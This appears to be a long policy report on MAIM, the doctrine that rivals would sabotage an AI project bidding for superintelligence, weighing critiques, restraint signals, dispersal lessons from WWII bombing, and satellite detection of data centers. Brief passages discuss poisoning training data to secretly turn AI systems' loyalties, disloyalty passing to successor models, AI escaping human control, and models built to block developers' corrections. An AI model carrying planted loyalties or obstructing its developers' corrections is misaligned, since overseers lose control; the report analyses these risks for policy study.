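If the forecast is right, many governments will conclude that they should defend themselves, which is the opposite of what the authors recommend. The case for staying vulnerable therefore also depends on showing that defenses would fail or would make war more likely. The authors think fortifying a giant data center is prohibitively hard, and that even rumors of fortification could frighten a rival into acting, so they want states to agree not to do it.

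If large AI projects are as hard to protect from sabotage as claimed, a country gives up very little by promising not to protect its own. If protection turns out to be practical, the country gives up much more, and each government would need strong evidence that its rivals were keeping the promise, because a rival that secretly protected its own project could sabotage all the others and be the only one to finish.

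If the forecast is wrong and rivals would not attack, a deliberately vulnerable project still risks theft and accidental escalation without deterring anyone.

### The defense against critics

Critics have argued that MAIM could provoke a war through bad intelligence, that its red lines are unclear, and that it would not stop a determined government. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all three objections in September 2025.

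Hendrycks and Khoja say that complaints about war are mostly complaints about the race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to a mistaken attack even without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM should be compared with disorganized sabotage, which they regard as the likely alternative. This comparison supports their case if governments would consider attacking anyway, but much less so if the doctrine itself helps persuade governments that attacking AI projects is normal.

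Hendrycks and Khoja also defend sabotage as legitimate. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues had called the threat unilateral and coercive. They answer that the pursuit of total dominance is the coercive act and could count as an act of war, which would make the threat of sabotage self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, most other governments would probably see a state that attacked a rival's data center as the aggressor.

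Their main red line is intelligence recursion. AI systems that only assist human researchers would not cross it. They think "AGI" is too vague to use, because nobody agrees on when a system has reached it.

David Abecassis objected that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the process taking months to years. If it took a year, and spies needed three months to confirm that it had begun, a rival would have nine months to act. If it took six weeks, the rival would find out too late, so in that case they would move the red line earlier and enforce it with inspections.

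The line is also easy to approach without crossing. AI can take over research one task at a time, and a lab could keep a few people approving its systems' decisions so that the work never became fully autonomous on paper. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can tolerate this kind of uncertainty. They write that American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested exactly where that limit is. Laws that require "reasonable" behavior also work without an exact definition. Governments could clarify the red lines through talks, and if talks failed, early sabotage would show that a rival had gone too far.

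A blackout, however, is obvious to everyone, while fully automated AI research could look from outside like a data center serving customers. A country can live with doubt about how a rival would respond to an attack on the rival's power grid, because it at least knows whether it has attacked. Under MAIM, the rival also has to work out whether the country has begun the research that would provoke a response. Ambiguity is therefore more dangerous for AI than for power grids unless spies or inspectors can see inside the data centers.

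Some critics argued that a government close to superintelligence would continue despite the threat of sabotage, because it would also lose the project by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that interference would still be useful, because a government that continued would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid the worst attacks. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs once it expected such a response. The critics' argument is strongest when most of the money has already been spent. A government that has not yet started can still save that money, so MAIM is more likely to prevent a project than to stop one that is nearly complete.

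Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last indefinitely. They hope it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states build a verification system that relies less on spying and sabotage. They argue that rivals would be unlikely to trust a voluntary halt unless each could detect cheating and stop it, and that the ability to sabotage would let them enforce an agreement.

### Deterrence by betrayal

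In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organization, added another threat to the argument. Its newsletter *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use* summarizes the center's paper on adversaries who turn AI systems against their own developers or users. They might secretly change a system's loyalties or openly take control of it. Developers train their models on a large share of the internet and cannot reliably filter out everything an adversary may have planted there. The center presents this "deterrence by betrayal" as a complement to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

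A disloyal AI that did research could pass its disloyalty on to a more capable successor, so developers who feared this would hesitate to hand AI research over to AIs, as intelligence recursion requires. Burying facilities and defending them from air attack would not remove this risk. A centralized project might be especially exposed if it built everything on one family of models, since a single successful manipulation could then affect all its work.

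But secret manipulation fits poorly with the clear warnings MAIM is supposed to provide. A developer that doesn't suspect tampering has no reason to slow down, and one that discovers the tampering can try to repair the model and continue. Tampering could also leave a very capable system under nobody's control, which is one of the two outcomes MAIM is meant to prevent.

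## The case for restraint and reassurance

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that a bid for AI dominance would alarm other countries, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Some want the leading country to make its project less frightening instead. Karl Mueller of RAND explains the logic in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Leaders considering an attack compare it with what they expect to happen if they hold back. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they saw their other prospects as desperate. A country can therefore discourage an attack by improving its rivals' prospects if they hold back, as well as by making the attack harder or more damaging to the attacker.

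### Seven conditions for deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, name seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think AI does not meet four of them and may not meet the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | No: progress comes in small steps, and none clearly justifies an attack |
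| Visible threat | Governments can see missiles coming in time to react | No: developers may hide their work, and outsiders may misjudge what a system can do |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows whom to hit back | No: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Retaliatory forces survive | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unclear: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Retaliation succeeds | The enemy cannot intercept the counterattack | Unclear: owners can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere |
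| Weapons stay under control | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | Unclear: AI systems may escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know that the other conditions hold | No: governments do not yet operate by MAIM's rules |

Hendrycks replied that intelligence recursion could serve as a red line because it would probably take months, long enough for spies to notice it and saboteurs to disrupt it.

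The comparison with the Cold War is partly unfair to MAIM because, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, sabotage can work without attribution or forces that survive a first strike. But seeing what a rival is doing matters more than it did then, because a saboteur can't wait for a signal as obvious as a missile launch.

A saboteur also risks nuclear retaliation, which a 2018 US policy document named as a possible response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

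### Objections from RAND and MIRI

Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, criticized MAIM in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (March 2025). Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) restates their main objections. They argued that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. They also argued that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack, so the threat of attack might encourage it to hurry. All three feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other so intensely that it misread what it saw.

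The point about hundreds of targets applies to the United States today, where the five largest sites hold only about 16% of the country's AI compute, but it would not apply to a national project on one or two campuses. Centralization would make the threat of sabotage more believable without improving the intelligence behind it.

The RAND paper also points out that the country in second place has less to lose. It might gladly give up its own weaker AI program to destroy the leader's. A US threat to retaliate with sabotage of its own would therefore do little to deter a rival that was already losing.

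*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the research nonprofit MIRI, argues that the line at fully automated research comes too late, because by then a rival would have very little time to detect the work and stop it. The abilities involved also improve gradually along with ordinary programming skill, and even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be. MIRI does not object to threats of force as such, since its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with airstrikes on rogue data centers if necessary.

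MIRI also finds MAIM's argument circular. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to admit inspectors. But without inspectors, a rival cannot tell whether anyone has crossed the line, so it does not know when to carry out the threat. The rival could threaten ordinary AI services or other assets to get inspectors in, but governments have good reasons to resist blackmail.

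Sabotage might only delay a project, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the US and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. The exercises were few, and their results depend on what the players believed about sabotage. MIRI also suggests that MAIM might work better than a simple cost-benefit calculation implies, because cautious leaders may abandon a project that will probably fail, even if the calculation favors continuing.

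MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Outsiders can observe these more easily than research inside a building, although such limits would also delay many benefits of AI. A centralized project would violate a strict enough limit on concentration by building its campus, before it had trained anything.

### What could count as proof of restraint

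In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the US could reassure rivals without giving up its lead in AI. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI would make doing so easy. The US could keep building powerful AI, but it would have to convince its rivals that it had made this decision.

Private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government can give them as readily as a peaceful one. Political scientists therefore look for signals that an aggressive government would lose too much by faking. Patell and Guest model four kinds. For example, suppose the US and China would each lose 50 in a preventive war, and China would lose 100 under American domination. An aggressive US government would gain 100 from domination, and a restrained one would gain nothing.

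Sunk costs are payments a state makes upfront and can't recover, such as funding for research on making AI obey rules. A restrained US would pay up to 50 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 150 because it would then also get to dominate. China therefore can't tell from the payment whether the US is restrained. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a monitoring office, have the same flaw because the US would owe them later whatever it did.

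A state can also commit itself by making a public promise that would be damaging to break. In this example, the damage would have to be at least 100 to restrain an aggressive government. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the US benefited, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish a dominant country.

The fourth kind, reducible costs, works like a deposit that the state pays now and recovers if it keeps its word. The deposit would also have to be worth at least 100, but it would not depend on anyone's anger.

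### Why promises may not last

The penalty needed to enforce the promise could grow enormously after the promise is made. If AI greatly enlarged the American economy, a deposit that seems ruinous to lose today might become trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that a restrained president may have an aggressive successor or may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

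China would then have to estimate the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. In the model, China holds back only if that chance is no higher than the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated, which is 50% on the figures above. This assumes that an attack would certainly stop the American project. If an attack had only a 50% chance of working, it would at best be no worse for China than holding back, even if China were certain of American aggression.

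In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that anything the US could say or do before gaining dominance would bind it afterward. But a dominant US might leave China alone out of self-interest. It might expect to lose a few cities to surviving warheads even in a war it was sure to win, or it might prefer trade and economic growth to a costly campaign.

Patell and Guest agree that a credible promise would be difficult to make if rivals were sure that the US was about to gain dominance and would abuse it. Real governments would be less sure. If China thought there was a 70% chance that AI could bring dominance, and a 60% chance that the US would get it in that case, it would put the danger at 42% even if it assumed that American aggression was certain. That is below the 50% at which war becomes worthwhile. The promise might also need to hold for only a few years, until China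 caught up.

By the same arithmetic, reassurance is less likely to prevent covert sabotage than missile strikes. If China would lose only 10 by carrying out an untraceable operation, the operation would be worthwhile at any danger above 10%. To prevent it, the US would have to persuade China that the chance of American aggression was below about 24%.

### What the US could actually do

Several of Patell and Guest's proposals need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how models should behave. That would take little effort, but training does not reliably make models follow the rules, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals. Delaney suggests that the models could also block attempts to build a successor without this rule. A rule that persisted this way would be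 more convincing, but it could stop developers from correcting a dangerous mistake.

Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though this would make it somewhat harder for the president to act quickly and secretly. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might miss an AI-enabled strike that involved no soldiers and was over in minutes. Congress would also have to close gaps in the rules on covert action, which let a president limit notice to a few congressional leaders. The Pentagon could open its most secret weapons programs to more oversight. But new rules for AI-designed weapons might alarm the governments they were meant to reassure, by giving the impression that such weapons were close.

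More ambitious measures would help enforce the promise. The US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the US broke its word. An aggressive US might try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. Also, a project that wanted to protect its best model weights could not safely load them onto chips abroad.

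The US could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or that shut down over a rival's territory. A weapon can detect its location much more easily than it can determine who started a war. But such weapons would reassure rivals only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and the US could prove that it had no unrestricted replacements. A switch could also cut the power to military data centers if the US struck first, but a false alarm could then disarm a country that had not attacked. Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

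### Restraint combined with resilience

Mazarr proposes a broader strategy of restraint, assurance and resilience. The US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, explain their intentions openly, and avoid using new capabilities to subjugate others. Both would improve their intelligence about AI and keep investing, so that neither fell far behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes dispersing, concealing and hardening AI infrastructure and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a resilient AI industry to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

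Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If so, rivals can tolerate each other's well-protected projects. But if automated research turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one, resilience would protect the project that rivals feared.

As Mueller points out, the strategy also conflicts with itself, because a country cannot maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He thinks most protective measures don't threaten anyone, since a spare transformer or a guarded fence has little offensive use. He is right about spare parts, and the same is true of chips spread over declared sites. Concealment is harder to justify, because a country that hides some of its data centers cannot also prove that it has no secret ones.

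### Whether one project is easier to trust

To trust an American promise about AI, inspectors would have to establish that the known systems were harmless and that no other powerful systems existed. A centralized project would make the known systems easier to check, because inspectors would have one organization to visit, one family of models to test and one authority to hold responsible. Finding hidden systems would still be difficult. The US has roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, so even a project that controlled 90% of them would leave 3 million elsewhere, about twice as many as Colossus 2 holds.

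Concentrating AI development in one place makes it easier to inspect but also easier to steal from. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would see both economic and military secrets. They want leading states and companies to make military systems recognizable, for instance by running them on separate hardware. A national project that used the same chips for the armed forces and the economy would make that separation harder. A centralized project would also have to admit foreign inspectors while keeping spies out.

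Centralization could make it more practical for a state to leave itself vulnerable on purpose. Mueller notes that the US would struggle to leave its AI industry exposed as a form of reassurance, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned. A single government project would remove much of that difficulty. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that states might agree to centralize their compute to preserve mutual vulnerability.

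Intentions would be harder to prove. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments give more weight to actions than to words. A project would start with a poor reputation in Beijing if its supporters had promoted it as a way to beat China and it might also disrupt Chinese projects, as Harris and Harris propose. A change of leadership could also redirect the whole project at once, whereas if several independent companies were doing the work, some might refuse to cooperate.

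Even so, leaving AI to private companies offers limited reassurance to rival states. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. And a government that wanted to use AI aggressively would need only one willing supplier.

Sharing control of a project might do more to reassure China. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China could help, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to moderate it. If the members kept the project's chips in several countries, America's partners would have some of the leverage of a host country that holds American chips as a deposit, provided they could actually cut off US access to the chips.

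## The case for dispersal and the record of wartime industry

Supporters of dispersal want a country's AI work to survive an attack whether or not its rivals trust its promises. They would spread out its chips, staff and production, store spare parts and prepare to rebuild. A rival that expects to cause only a short setback has less to gain from attacking.

The amount of computing lost to an attack depends on how much capacity it destroys and how long repairs take. A country loses one month's worth of computing if half its compute is down for two months, or if a tenth is down for ten months. Dispersal limits what one strike can destroy, while spare parts and repair crews shorten the outage. A single large site with a large stock of spare transformers might therefore recover as well as a scattered network that had none.

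In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Brian Jackson makes a broader argument for resilience. He separates the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it. AI will bring accidents, misuse and social disruption as well as benefits, and he argues that the winner of the marathon will be whoever has the most benefit left after subtracting the harm. A country that loses the sprint could still win the marathon if it copes better with the harm.

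Greater resilience to the damage advanced AI causes lets a later developer overtake the leader quickly only when that damage is nearly as large as the gains. Suppose the first country to build advanced AI gains 100 a year from it and loses 98 to the damage. A second country starts two years later and suffers 5% less damage, the advantage Jackson uses in his illustration. It nets 6.9 a year against the leader's 2, and its total net gain passes the leader's less than three years after the leader's start. If the leader loses only 50 a year, the second country needs the same 5% advantage for much longer, and overtakes 42 years after the leader's start.

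Jackson writes about the damage that AI systems cause, not about attacks on the data centers that run them. Most of the evidence about how dispersed industries cope with attack comes from the Second World War.

### Germany's aircraft factories

In 1944 the US government set up the US Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what its bombing had achieved. The survey's staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, questioned nearly all the surviving political and military leaders, and tracked down official records. Its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) gives the overall findings, and its *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) covers dispersal in more detail.

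Germany prepared its aircraft industry for air attack before the war. It built new plants in open country and usually limited each building to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant had several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. Karl Frydag, who chaired the industry's main committee, estimated that this layout alone made the plants 20 to 25% less efficient than plants housed in one large building.

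In 1942 the German Air Ministry finished a study of how to disperse the whole aircraft industry. The high command disliked the plan because it was defensive, and manufacturers thought it would be inefficient and costly. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers hit 23 plants making airframes (aircraft without their engines) and three making engines in six days. Karl Otto Saur, the official in charge of the dispersal, said that by 1 March bombs had damaged three quarters of the airframe plants.

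Saur planned to break up 27 main airframe plants into 729 small ones. Production had moved into about 300 by the end of the war. Engine makers went from 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944. Aircraft production rose while all this was going on, and the Allies did not realize it:

| Period | Aircraft built per month | Allied estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1943 | 1,985 | 2,030 |
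| Second half of 1943 | 2,172 | 2,115 |
| First half of 1944 | 2,811 | 1,870 |
| Second half of 1944 | about 3,800 | 1,870 |

The last row follows from the annual totals for 1944. Germany built 39,807 aircraft that year, while the Allies estimated that it built 22,440. Monthly output more than doubled between February and July, then fell to 3,155 by December. Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), an economic history of Nazi Germany, gives lower monthly totals but a steeper rise, from 1,323 in February to 3,538 in September.

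Dispersal does not explain this growth. Tooze points out that even the simplest fighter took six months to build from raw material, so measures that began in February could not have their full effect before August. Much of the increase came from workers and engine capacity that the Air Ministry had secured in 1943. Officials then brought in capacity from the tank industry, gave aircraft makers first claim on materials and imposed a 72-hour week. They also relied on terror and forced labor. By the summer of 1944, SS subcontractors using concentration camp prisoners produced about 35% of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg, one of the camps that supplied the factory, and at its satellite camps.

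The industry also had spare capacity, because most plants worked a single shift before 1944. In theory, they could lose half their capacity and make up for it with a second shift. The Survey considered this very important, but according to *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* (2021), the historians Horst Boog, Williamson Murray and Richard Overy later stressed the limits on the industry's capacity and efficiency. Spare capacity may therefore explain less of the recovery than the Survey thought.

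A better test of dispersal is to compare what Germany built with what it would have built without the bombing. The Survey compared actual output with official plans and found a shortfall of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which Germany built 53,000. It attributed about half the shortfall to the destruction of airframe plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On these figures, dispersal reduced planned production by about an eighth. The Survey thought Germany would probably have lost at least as much production if it had not dispersed, so dispersal may have saved little production overall. The estimate assumes that the factories could have met their plans, as Frydag believed.

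### What the factories paid for dispersal

Frydag estimated that dispersed production needed 20% more workers for jobs such as transporting parts, inspecting them and chasing late deliveries. Managers were even harder to find, because every small plant needed someone capable of running it.

New plants also needed their own jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly. By February 1944, Allied attacks had forced Focke-Wulf to put about 3 million hours of labor into jigs and other tools. Toolmakers then had to equip hundreds of small plants as well, and the resulting bottleneck helps explain why aircraft production missed its targets later that year. To keep parts interchangeable, manufacturers sent master jigs from place to place for checking, which became harder as the transport system broke down.

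Moving a factory sometimes did more harm than bombing it. In June 1944 BMW started moving engine production from Munich to a railway tunnel in Alsace. It finished in September, as the Allied armies were approaching, and had to move everything back. The Survey found that BMW lost more engines through the move than in the earlier raids. Junkers spent about 50 million marks on dispersal, and its move to tunnels at Nordhausen set engine production back three months.

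Quality suffered less. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained that landing wheels from different plants did not always match, but the Survey found no conclusive evidence that production problems had reduced aircraft performance by more than 5 to 10%. But dispersal made it very hard to introduce new designs, because engineers had to change the work at many sites instead of one.

In return, the Allies lost track of their targets. Messerschmitt had the most success with small wooden factories hidden in forests, and the Allies never discovered the exact location of any of them. One at Gauting took two months to build and cost 700,000 marks for 60,000 square feet of working space. An underground plant at Kematen cost nearly six times as much, and after ten months it had only 27,000 square feet and was still unfinished. The Gauting plant lost about 50 hours a month to air raid alerts,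 while Kematen lost none.

### Ball bearings, oil and railways

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, and the Allies rightly assumed that German industry could not do without bearings. American bombers attacked in August 1943, and by September production there had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. But the Americans lost 36 of 200 aircraft in that raid and 62 of 228 in another that October. They could not sustain such losses and did not return for four months.

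The Germans used the time to disperse production and redesign equipment to take other types of bearing. They also had large stocks to draw on. Production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

The synthetic oil industry did not recover in the same way. Thirteen plants made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel, and three new ones made the rest. The plants were too large and complex to break up easily. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants. The largest plant, Leuna, was running again within about ten days of each of the first four attacks. But bombers attacked it 22 times in all, and it averaged only 9% of capacity from the first raid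 to the end of the war. Germany had almost exhausted its oil stocks within six months. The same plants supplied much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives, so the damage also hurt ammunition production.

The railways mattered even more to a dispersed industry, which had to move parts between hundreds of places. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in August 1944 but only 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. The aircraft report said that "dispersal defeated itself." Aircraft factories that had survived the bombing could no longer get engines and parts.

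These industries are harder to compare because they were attacked at different stages of the war. The Allies dropped over three times as many bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944 as in all of 1943. They dropped about 12,000 tons on the ball-bearing plants and more than 18,000 on Leuna alone. Attacks on bearings might also have been decisive if the bombers had been able to keep going back. According to HistoryNet's review of Tooze's book, he thinks raids on industrial choke points might have hobbled the German war economy as early as 1943.

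The Allies also missed some weak points. They left the power system largely alone, partly because they thought Germany could make up for local losses by switching electricity between regions. Germany could not do this, and 45 power stations had almost 40% of its generating capacity. For the V-2 rocket, Germany planned three suppliers for each component made outside the main underground plant, any two of which could meet demand. The exception was the pump and turbine unit, which came from a single factory at Jenbach in Austria. The Survey noted that Allied intelligence never found out how vulnerable that factory was.

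### Underground plants, Britain and Japan

Underground factories also depended on outside services. Daimler-Benz made engine parts in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp damaged the machines and falling rock killed workers. An air raid in March 1945 did no serious damage inside the mine, but it hit the power cables, the main water plant, the access road and the railway. The managers concluded that an underground plant needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry.

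Britain began duplicating its aircraft industry before the war. From 1936 the government paid car companies to build and run additional aircraft and engine plants, known as shadow factories. When German bombers wrecked the main Spitfire works in Southampton in September 1940, a shadow factory near Birmingham had already started making the same aircraft. Britain built the second plant while the first was still working, whereas Germany had to take machines out of production and move them during a bombing campaign.

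Japan waited even longer than Germany to disperse its factories. Its aircraft makers began doing so on a large scale only after American bombers started hitting their plants in late 1944, and many of the new tunnels and workshops were not ready when the war ended. Japan's home islands received about 160,800 tons of bombs, compared with 1.36 million tons within Germany's borders, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). Japan's experience is weaker evidence about dispersal than Germany's because a naval blockade was also cutting off its oil and raw materials.

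### Shared inputs for AI

Scattering data centers would protect the chips already inside them, but not the supply of new ones. New chips would still come from the same Taiwanese factories and go through advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished unit. Even with a hundred data centers, a country that relied on one source of chips would have the same kind of weakness Germany had with its V-2 pumps.

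Suppose US compute grows as fast as the world total, about 2.6-fold a year. If chip deliveries stopped, after a year the country would have 38% of the compute it had expected. Losing its five largest data centers today would leave it with about 84% of its present compute. But a halt in chip production would take longer to have an effect, because existing chips can keep working for years, unlike the oil that Germany burned and constantly had to replace. A country that already had enough compute to finish its project might not need the fabs at all.

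Electricity is more like oil, because data centers use it continuously and can store very little. Ten small sites on one regional grid could all lose power together. Sites on separate grids, or with their own power plants, would be safer, though gas-fired plants would still depend on pipelines.

Transformers, which convert electricity to the voltage a site needs, are more like ball bearings in that they last long enough to stockpile. The long waiting lists that Harris and Harris reported make a stockpile more valuable. Standard designs would also help. When bombs destroyed Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies in May 1944, other companies making the same aircraft had identical ones to spare.

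Dispersed data centers would depend on fiber-optic cables, in part as dispersed German factories depended on railways. Sites that serve customers or run separate experiments could continue for a time without long-distance links, but sites training one model together would have to stop exchanging updates. Data can often take another route if a cable fails, and rerouting it is easier than rerouting a train loaded with aircraft wings. But several routes may share a bridge or a building, so a map of the data centers alone would not show how well a country had dispersed.

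An AI program would probably have less slack than the German factories did. Data centers already run day and night, so they cannot add a second shift. The best substitute for a second shift is the many chips that serve customers. A government could switch these to research after an attack, though this would do some harm to the economy.

### Where the comparison with wartime factories fails

Dispersal is in one respect easier for AI than it was for aircraft production. A developer can copy model weights to another site and carry on with any suitable chips there, whereas an aircraft company had to build each new set of jigs. However, copying the weights also increases the risk of theft.

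Chip production is much harder to disperse than aircraft assembly. Messerschmitt could assemble jet fighters in wooden sheds, but advanced AI chips require fabs with extremely clean rooms and specialized machines that few companies can make. A country could spread chip production over several large fabs, but that would take years, so starting early is an even greater advantage than it was for aircraft.

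The equipment inside a data center may also be harder to salvage than German machine tools were, because nearly all of it is electrical. The machine tools often survived when the building around them collapsed, and by September 1944 bombing had destroyed only about 5% of those in the engine industry. The Survey found that fire did much more damage to motors and electrical controls.

Wartime bombing was also inaccurate, with only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe falling within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A modern missile or drone can hit a chosen building, so an attacker needs far fewer weapons for each site. At the $20,000 per strike suggested in Harris and Harris's report, an attacker could hit 300 sites for about $6 million, far less than they would cost to build. Dispersal would then protect a country mainly from attackers that could not find or reach every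 site, or did not want to attack so many places at once.

A short delay could also matter more in an AI race than it did to German industry. The raids of February 1944 failed to stop aircraft production, but the Survey credited the attacks of early 1944 with destroying hundreds of aircraft that might otherwise have opposed the Normandy landings. A rival close to superintelligence might need to delay its competitor by only a few months. Rebuilding as quickly as Germany did could then still be too slow, so a country would need enough undamaged chips to continue its most important work immediately.

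## Whether a gigawatt-scale project could be hidden

Messerschmitt's forest factories survived partly because the Allies never worked out exactly where they were. A government that could hide its main AI project as well would need air defenses much less, and it could escape the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on. But a gigawatt-scale campus is far bigger than a wooden factory, and anyone can now buy satellite photographs of it.

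A rival may want to know whether a site exists, what its owner uses it for, and how capable the resulting models are. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment. That equipment reveals that a site exists, but much less about the work done there.

### What gives a large site away

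A site is easiest to follow during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the stages visible from orbit, from cleared land and foundations to the steel frame, roof and cooling equipment. Before the roof goes on, the floor may show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans. The finished building could pass for a warehouse, but the equipment around it reveals its purpose. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

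Photographs can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15.

Ordinary satellite cameras can't see through clouds or into buildings. The Federation of American Scientists warns that imagery is much better for tracking a known site than for finding an unknown one. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post that narrows the search to a city or county. An intelligence agency has more satellites and analysts, but it may have to search a whole country without such a tip.

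A project could avoid publicity more easily than it could hide its heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site whose chips draw a gigawatt has to remove about a gigawatt of heat. Doing this by evaporation would take about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 meters across, which should be enough to show warm roofs and chillers. The Federation of American Scientists lists this use of thermal imaging as a subject for future research, so there is little public evidence yet of how well it works.

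The site also needs as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. That requires either heavy transmission lines or a power plant on site, with exhaust stacks and a fuel supply. A utility would notice a customer this large with nearly constant demand day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, and a foreign government would need the utility's records to see the pattern.

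Chip purchases also leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think further work could account for all but about a million. That many would fill one of the world's largest sites, so sales records alone cannot rule out a hidden campus.

Smugglers try to keep chips from being traced. CNAS (2025) describes resellers who use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. One reseller reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and it would take more than 400 orders of that size to collect a million chips. A country that makes its own chips can avoid foreign sales records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) can assign Huawei's chips only to Chinese customers as a group. Very large orders may still become known.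 The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a reported order, for a one-gigawatt site, that Huawei could not fill from existing stock.

People could also reveal a hidden project. Hendrycks expects outsiders to notice if several hundred leading researchers go missing, although a project could avoid this by leaving them in their usual jobs. Spies could also report from inside. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state hacking organizations with 1,000 or more staff that can recruit agents at every level of a project and study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Outsiders don't know how often such efforts succeed, because the agencies keep their successes secret.

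### From cooling fans to chips at Horinger

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. It identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures the fans, then multiplies the number of units by the heat each can remove. It subtracts the heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate the power available to computing hardware, then divides by the power needed for each chip and its surrounding equipment to estimate the number of chips.

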